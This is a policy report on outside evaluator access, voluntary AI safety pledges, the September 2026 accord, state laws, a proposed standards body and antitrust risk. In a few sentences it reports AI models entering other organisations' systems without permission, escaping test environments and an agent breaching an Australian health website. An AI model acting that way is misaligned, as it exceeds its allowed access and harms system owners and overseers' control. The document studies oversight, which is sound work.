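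In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees office space, company computers and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
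2. At the second level, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove some details, and they can publicly challenge the cuts.
3. The third level, which only METR has so far, adds employee-like access to similar rights of publication.

McCandlish said that this programme is separate from the November assessment. Its terms are better on paper, because Anthropic may remove only narrowly defined material and cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. Under the same rule in November, Anthropic would have had to show that each cut fit a definition, and METR could have disputed any that did not.

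These terms resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR had asked all developers for private interviews with staff, publication without long delays, and openness about the limits of access.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, so it lets experts see the evidence and report their conclusions. It says its evaluators should understand frontier models, own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money. The announcement came about two weeks after developers promised the White House to work with external auditors or evaluators.

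Anthropic chose METR and its other evaluators itself. A company could pick evaluators it expected to be lenient, although the criticism METR has published makes it an unlikely choice for that purpose. The simplest protection would be to have someone else choose, as foundations and academics did at Social Science One.

### Legal protection for people nobody invited

Most researchers who test AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid what they need to do, such as trying to get past the safeguards. They risk losing their accounts or, in the worst case, being sued.

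In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the order did not prevent exceptions for research in the public interest.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI testing, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support. Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report what they find responsibly. That promise would be little help to a researcher whose account had been suspended, so under the technical part the company would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, or at least to let an independent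 party decide who qualifies and hear appeals.

Progress since then has been modest and mostly voluntary. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for research on AI trustworthiness. It found that the main obstacle was account rules, which copyright law could not change. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who report software flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing, which protects researchers only if the developer has adopted it.

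A safe harbour would mainly help people who test models already on sale. It would not have let anyone see the test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models. Researchers need an invitation or a legal right to see those scores. The European Union has created such a right for social media data. Since October 2025, researchers studying certain risks to society can apply to a national regulator for internal data from the largest platforms. A platform may object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides.

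## Safety pledges made to governments and how they were kept

AI companies have mostly dealt with governments through pledges that nobody can enforce, whereas a European regulator can make a large social media platform give access to its data. The leading developers made such pledges to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and to President Trump in September 2026.

### The White House commitments of 2023

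Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 accepted essentially the same eight commitments. The table gives the average score that the companies later received for each one from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

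| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have inside and outside experts attack new models to find dangers | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about risks | 53% |
| Model weight security | Guard the parameters of unreleased models | 23% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 92% |
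| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research on social risks | Work on bias, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and educate the public | 35% |

The commitments had no deadlines. The White House said the companies would start immediately, and the companies said they intended to continue until regulations on the same issues came into force.

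The promises also covered less than they seemed to. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so on a strict reading, a company that signed in July and never surpassed GPT-4 had promised very little. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, so the Seoul pledge also covered developers in China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

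Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define what level of risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework. At least seven of the 16 companies have now done so, namely xAI and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the company sets its own threshold, tests its own model and can rewrite the framework later. Critics thought Anthropic weakened its framework in 2025, but it still had one, as the pledge required.

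### How the 2025 study scored the companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that kept the original wording. To decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, they looked for documents that identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority, and they found this evidence only for Google and Inflection.

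The researchers used only material that the companies had published themselves by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers each independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

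The weakest area was the security of model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The study's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this area and its results section gives 23%, but the area comes last on either figure. The difference is due to Palantir, which the study lists among the companies with no points but gives full marks in its detailed table.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI.

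The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Two of the 30 indicators reward sharing information with other companies, which the Forum makes easier, but those two can explain at most 7 points of the gap. The members are also large developers that publish a lot about their models, and all six were among the first to sign. King and Lenox followed chemical companies over ten years, but this study measured every company at a single date, so it cannot show whether joining the Forum improved any company's conduct.

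### Why a low score does not prove a broken promise

A score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company may have strict controls on access to its model weights but not disclose them, partly because a description would help a thief. It may also have confidentially told a government agency about a danger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

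Some promises barely applied to the companies that made them. Several signatories pledged to protect model weights but mostly use other developers' models and have few weights of their own.

A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign of a broken promise when the promise was to publish. Only five of the 16 companies received the point for reporting their safety tests: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company that did not receive it could still reply that it had released no model powerful enough for the commitment to apply.

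High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no models that produce sound or images. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents abuse material from being detected. A company could also earn points for things it would have done without any pledge.

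The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how safely they behave. Poor disclosure is still a serious problem for the 2023 pledges, because one of their stated aims was to earn public trust, and more than a year later the public could not tell whether the companies had kept most of them. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress and found action on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly agrees with the later study.

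Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what would count as keeping them, fit each company's role and require regular public reports.

### The accord of September 2026

The next large pledge followed a series of accidents. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

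On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The accord has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
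2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and three of them are planning a body that would turn pledges into testable standards. The accord commits the companies to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text.

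Industry wrote the first draft of the pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Meta head Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson discussed concerns about AI regulation at the dinner. Zuckerberg then sent a draft to other executives, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped bring in more companies.

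Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Both had signed the 2023 and 2024 pledges. Their decision not to sign shows how easily a company can skip a voluntary scheme, even one the president sponsors.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised them before. The duty to involve an outside auditor and a board committee goes further than the 2023 commitments, which asked for outside experts to test models but not to check the company's own controls.

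### The dates set in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the six companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with Trump's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
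| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have its independent board committee meet | 31 January 2027 |

The last promise is weaker than the others. According to the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, each company only "will aim" to have its committee meet by then to review compliance.

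The accord's dates make it easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since the test is whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive the first report a year later. The minimum standards are also internal, so six companies could each adopt a different minimum.

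### Who chooses the auditor, who reads the report and what follows a breach

The accord does not say who chooses or pays the auditors. It has no rules on their qualifications, independence or methods, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, and gives the government no role in selecting or approving them. The December statement says the companies will hire the auditors, so presumably they will also pay them.

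Anthropic and OpenAI had already picked outside evaluators by then and may count them towards the pledge. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the staff who run the joint business would still want to keep it. METR does not have this conflict because it takes no payment for its evaluations.

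In November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. In many cases, OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and can choose which of its staff they interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce can see only models and documents that OpenAI has approved. Mother Jones is not a neutral source, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come largely from the terms that OpenAI and the assessors announced.

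The board committee receives the auditors' reports, but the accord does not require the company to publish them or give them to the government. When an auditor finds a serious problem, an independent director can press management to delay the model, but the accord does not say what the committee must do. Directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may want the model released.

Neither the accord nor the December statement sets a penalty for a breach, and the accord names no agency to supervise compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Existing law may offer some remedy, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about an audit could count as deception. But it would be hard to accuse a company of deception if it missed a deadline and admitted it.

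### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It also requires developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. California can therefore enforce promises that companies could break without penalty under the Seoul commitments, although each company still decides how strict its promises are.

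New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadlines. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

A $1 million fine would not trouble a company with billions in revenue. In the invented example of the five AI companies, skipping safety tests saved each one $6 million a year, so a single fine would not have changed their decision to skip the tests. The law may work better through publicity and the risk that an official finding would help people who sue the company.

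Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The accord could bring auditors in a year earlier, which is an advantage of pledges over statutes. However, the Illinois law will require companies to continue the audits even if they are unhappy with the first one.

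If a company discovered a critical incident on 1 March 2027, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March by law. The accord, which is a pledge, would not require it to tell any authority. The task force has since planned procedures for companies to report such problems to the government, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*.

These state laws may not last in their present form. The federal government planned to identify "onerous" state AI laws for possible legal challenge and to consider withholding broadband money from states that have them. By April 2026 it had missed some of its deadlines for this, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

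### Australia's plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 November it announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties for frontier AI companies that operate in the country:

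- keep security controls at every stage of development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The government has not published a draft law or a starting date. It has yet to define a frontier AI company, say what "rapidly" means or decide how much evaluators may see. Companies will probably fight hardest over evaluators' access, judging by what OpenAI and Anthropic have wanted to control in their voluntary arrangements.

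A government review of the break-in also recommended exploring limits on how the authorities may use what a company reports about its own incidents. Such limits would address the Frontier Model Forum's concern that mandatory reporting makes companies less willing to share information. They would have to be narrow, because otherwise a company could escape punishment for negligence by reporting it.

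### Do pledges prepare the way for law or delay it?

The 2023 signatories said their promises would last until regulation arrived, and according to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, President Biden issued an executive order that made some safety measures compulsory.

Later laws in California, New York and Illinois also resemble the Seoul commitments in requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, and Australia plans a similar requirement. Several large developers already had such frameworks when legislators wrote these rules, which made it hard for the industry to argue that compliance was impossible and gave legislators examples to copy. Some of these ideas might have reached the statutes without the summit, because Anthropic and other companies had begun writing frameworks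 before it.

With audits, the law came first. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, two months before the companies promised external auditors in the accord, so legislators cannot have copied the accord. The companies may have found the promise easier to make because they would soon have to hire auditors anyway.

The evidence for delay comes mainly from the federal government. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap for legislation that Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. On the day he signed it, Trump also promised not to limit AI development. Johnson said the proposals for AI legislation in an earlier House report were obsolete.

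An executive order of June 2026 shows how a voluntary scheme can weaken as the industry negotiates over it. The order asks developers to submit powerful models for government testing before release. An earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days, and the final version up to 30. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or permits for new models. Industry figures and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, had lobbied against the earlier draft. Sacks praised the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

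The details of the testing scheme were still confidential in September, when a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish them (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Legislators can hardly judge whether a voluntary scheme makes a law unnecessary, or use it as a model for one, if they cannot read it.

None of this proves that the pledges delayed legislation. Trump opposed new AI rules before the accord, and Congress had failed to agree on a law for other reasons. Proof would require evidence that legislators dropped a bill because of the pledges, and no such case has come to light. Three large states passed AI laws after the 2023 and 2024 pledges, which weighs against a strong version of the claim.

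Pledges probably help governments that already want a law and give an excuse to those that do not. California could use the companies' frameworks as a starting point for a law, while the White House could present the accord as a substitute for one. The same companies signed pledges in both cases, so the government's attitude probably mattered more than the pledge.

Congress could test the signatories' intentions with a bill that would write the accord's four layers into law, add penalties, and require audit summaries to be published. The companies have already promised most of what the bill would require, so their objections would show which promises they want to be able to break.

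## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Each company that signed the White House accord of September 2026 can write its own minimum safety standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a common body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write them. They modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers. A government agency can overrule FINRA, and the proposal the companies started from included a similar agency, but they left it out.

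### What Hassabis proposed

Demis Hassabis published the proposal on 14 July 2026, while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He stopped running Google's AI work in August but remains DeepMind's chair and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a US standards body that the federal government would oversee and the industry would mostly pay for. The body would need a lot of money to attract skilled staff and buy computing power for large-scale tests. A review would go roughly like this:

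1. The body sets minimum scores on a group of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. A model that reaches them counts as "frontier-class".
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it with federal agencies and the government's National Laboratories. They check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tries to deceive people or get past its safeguards.
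4. After release, the developer and the body work together on any critical flaws that come to light.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before launch would apparently have complied. Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, and companies that disliked compulsory testing would have a reason to keep finding fault with the tests.

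Developers would help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to write its own tests later, keep them hidden so that companies cannot train their models to pass, and update them perhaps every quarter. That pace is ambitious, given that MLCommons' published English grades for AILuminate all concern models from 2024.

The written proposal includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board but does not specify how many. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Industry, government and open-source developers would hold the other seats. He did not explain who would appoint the independent members.

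If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies. This would be its most far-reaching power and the one most likely to conflict with competition law.

### Two plans with a larger role for government

Three days after Hassabis published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The story, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Wall Street and Silicon Valley would set the safety standards together. Financial firms wanted protection from AI-aided cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted an end to improvised restrictions such as the export controls on Fable 5.

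The SEC is an odd choice to supervise AI safety. Its staff know securities markets, and in July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. Anthropic has since gone public, which allows the SEC to punish it for misleading investors but not for releasing a dangerous model. Bloomberg's sources did not make clear what the new regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

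Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency to which Congress would give the power to block unsafe models. It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Axios described Amodei and Hassabis as differing mainly over who should hold the authority.

A federal agency would avoid the conflict of interest created by industry votes and money, but it would need an act of Congress and would struggle to hire good engineers on government pay. Hassabis's body could start sooner because it would need only the companies' consent. The two designs would become more alike once Hassabis's body became compulsory, because the rulings in the Alpine case suggest that a government agency would have to review any decision that shut a company out of its market.

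### How the federal route stalled

Supporters of federal oversight had already been defeated in June 2026, when an executive order left testing voluntary. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had joined David Sacks in persuading the White House to shelve a draft in May, although OpenAI supported it. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the version that Trump signed had the National Security Agency decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need review.

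Over the summer, officials circulated a draft of another order, for a self-regulatory organisation covering the makers of the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that it failed to advance in August. The draft did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also publicly opposed the idea, according to 李's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on industry standards before the government did anything more.

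Zuckerberg objected to a private authority as well as a public one. Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The accord Zuckerberg drafted later in September follows that principle.

Even a signed order would have put only part of Hassabis's plan into effect. A president can direct federal agencies, but stopping a private company from selling a model would probably require a law, and Congress was deadlocked.

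### What the three companies are planning

On 12 September Amodei published an essay that urged the industry to slow down. Hassabis, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed it the same day. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

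The Standards Authority had apparently not opened by early December. One news aggregator reported an October launch, but that does not match The Information's account, and none of the three companies seems to have announced a launch.

李 lists four planned tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety pledges they have already made
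- certify independent auditors.

The work on pledges could be the most useful. The accord, for example, commits companies to controls that stop their models from hacking into other people's systems. A standard could specify how long to test for this, which tools to give the model and how many break-ins count as failure. Outsiders could then tell whether a company had kept its promise, which Wang and colleagues often could not do with the 2023 commitments.

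The Standards Authority may not exist by the accord's December deadline for hiring auditors, so it may certify auditors too late for the first audits. Companies would then choose their auditors before the Authority had defined what an auditor must be able to do. The Authority could still make them replace an unqualified auditor in 2027, but only if they had agreed to accept its decisions.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models, and wanted to add more tests. If the authority runs no tests, it will depend on what CAISI and other testers can check, but if it does run them, a body created by three developers will both set the tests and judge the results.

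Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. It is hard to see how a voluntary body could apply a standard to a company that has not joined.

No one had set out the authority's enforcement powers either. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, as saying of voluntary schemes in general that without penalties "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He thinks international standard-setters such as the Basel committee, which sets rules for banks, succeeded because countries and firms faced real consequences for ignoring them.

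The candidates for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until June, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject as well as almost anyone, but appointing either would create a conflict of interest. METR would presumably seek certification from the authority, and Christiano has a duty to the OpenAI Foundation, which is linked to one of the authority's founders.

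The table compares the four designs.

| | Hassabis's body | Treasury-backed plan | Amodei's agency | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Oversees the body | The SEC oversees the body | Runs the agency | None at first |
| Who pays | Mostly the industry | Unclear | Presumably taxpayers | Presumably the member firms |
| Who sets the standards | A board with independent experts | Financial and AI companies jointly | Officials | Undecided |
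| Who can stop a release | Nobody at first, then the body | Unclear | The agency | Undecided |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum and could have asked it to do this work. A new body can take on tasks the Forum has avoided, such as testing, and lets the three companies proceed without Meta, which sits on the Forum's board. But a person who had worked with the Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up an institution, whether or not it solves the problem.

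OpenAI also supports an effort called Appia, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check (*Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). If several bodies publish competing standards, a developer may be able to choose the easiest.

### Design advice from the Council on Foreign Relations

In July, before the federal route stalled, the Council on Foreign Relations published advice on how to design such a body. One of its three writers had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and another had been the chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards agency. They thought a FINRA-style body could work, depending on how its designers settled several open questions.

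One of these questions is how the authority would handle secrets. Unlike FINRA's examiners, its testers might come across information that a foreign army would want, such as an unreleased model's ability to hack into power stations. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Strict secrecy could turn it into an arm of the intelligence services without their usual protections. But if it avoided such tests, the US might first learn about a dangerous ability from an enemy.

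Companies currently give evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements, and for one release at a time. The Standards Authority could address this in its membership contract, for instance by requiring each company to provide access for three years, even if it resigned during that time.

The advice also raises the question of whether anyone outside the US would trust an American body funded by American companies. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo have their own views on AI safety. The public may care more about jobs, privacy and inequality than about the dangers that companies and security agencies want to measure. TechCentral adds that Hassabis's proposal gives African governments no say in a body that could decide which models reach their markets.

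The council's first recommendation is to separate three jobs and pay for them differently:

- *Specifications* define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should go into them.
- *Infrastructure* consists of the shared tools for running tests. Companies should pay for it, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- *Evaluation* applies the specifications to a particular model, using the shared tools.

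Under this arrangement, a company could pay for the computers that run a biology test, but not for the people who decide which score is too dangerous. The split looks affordable because writing specifications mostly takes experts' time, while large-scale testing needs expensive computing power. Foundations or a government could pay for the specifications while the industry covers most of the total cost.

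The Standards Authority's main job, as The Information's sources described it, would be to write specifications. The companies that have to meet them would presumably pay for this work. The Authority could raise outside money for it instead, but that would not fully protect it from the companies' influence, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to write the specifications are employees or shareholders of those companies.

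### A member that fails a test

Suppose Company A plans to release a model on 31 March and submits it for review on 1 March. On 20 March the testers report that the model can take over a simulated company network without help. Company A thinks the simulation is unrealistic. A rival is about to launch a competing product, and each week of delay would cost Company A $20 million.

In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, Company A could release the model on time. But federal agencies would have helped with the tests and would know the result. The Commerce Department could impose export controls, as it did on Fable 5, because the proposal leaves its existing powers in place. Company A might wait to avoid this. Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish the result, so customers might never hear of it.

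In the compulsory stage, Company A would have to keep the model off the US market until it passed. The company could add safeguards and resubmit the model. If it disputed the test, it would need a way to appeal, but Hassabis's proposal does not mention one. The speed of appeals would matter far more than it does at FINRA. A ten-week appeal would cost Company A $200 million, and one as long as some brokers have faced would outlast the model's commercial life.

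The ban would also apply only in the United States. Company A could sell the model abroad, and if Company A or a foreign developer published the weights there, Americans could download them the same day.

Under the industry-only plan, nobody outside the companies could stop the release. The authority might advise against it, publish the result or expel Company A, but the planners had not decided on any of these. If the rules allowed it, Company A could also resign on 21 March, before the authority announced anything. A contract requiring the authority to publish every result, even if the member had since resigned, would close this gap.

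California could also fine Company A up to $1 million if the company's own safety framework ruled out releasing such a model. The maximum fine equals the cost of about eight hours' delay at $20 million a week.

In theory, the other members could put more pressure on Company A by agreeing not to sell it computing power or do business with its customers until it passed. But a joint refusal by competitors to deal with a rival is one of the oldest forms of illegal boycott. A voluntary body needs penalties to be effective, yet harsher penalties increase its legal risk.

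### When safety cooperation breaks competition law

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts generally treat an agreement between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the reason for it. They judge most other agreements, including industry standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

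Safety counts for less in that weighing than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a group cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

Companies can also use standards to exclude rivals. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had filled a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's electrical code. Many local governments turned the code into law, so the vote closed much of the market to plastic pipe. The court ruled that the leading steel company was not immune from an antitrust claim.

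The table applies these principles to agreements that AI companies might make. No court seems to have ruled on any of them yet.

| What the companies agree to do | Likely legal risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Report incidents in the same format | Low |
| Use a common test, with each company free to decide what to do about the result | Low, if other developers can take it too |
| Release no model that fails the test | Uncertain: it depends on whether the test measures a real danger and gives rivals a fair chance to pass |
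| Wait three months before every release | High, because customers lose products whether or not they are dangerous |
| Stop improving their models at a fixed level | Very high |

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to the last of these in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based partly on "perplexity", until they can understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. If rivals agreed among themselves never to go below a certain figure, they would be limiting the quality of what they sell, whereas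 Congress could impose the same limit lawfully.

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their main evidence is the response to Amodei's essay on 12 September. They also cite a statement from July in which senior staff at several companies described competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

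The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives who publicly praise a rival's essay have not necessarily made one. A formal body with written rules on slowing down would give future plaintiffs much better evidence of an agreement.

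A successful plaintiff in a US antitrust case can recover three times the damage. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months, the damage would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

### What the authorities have said

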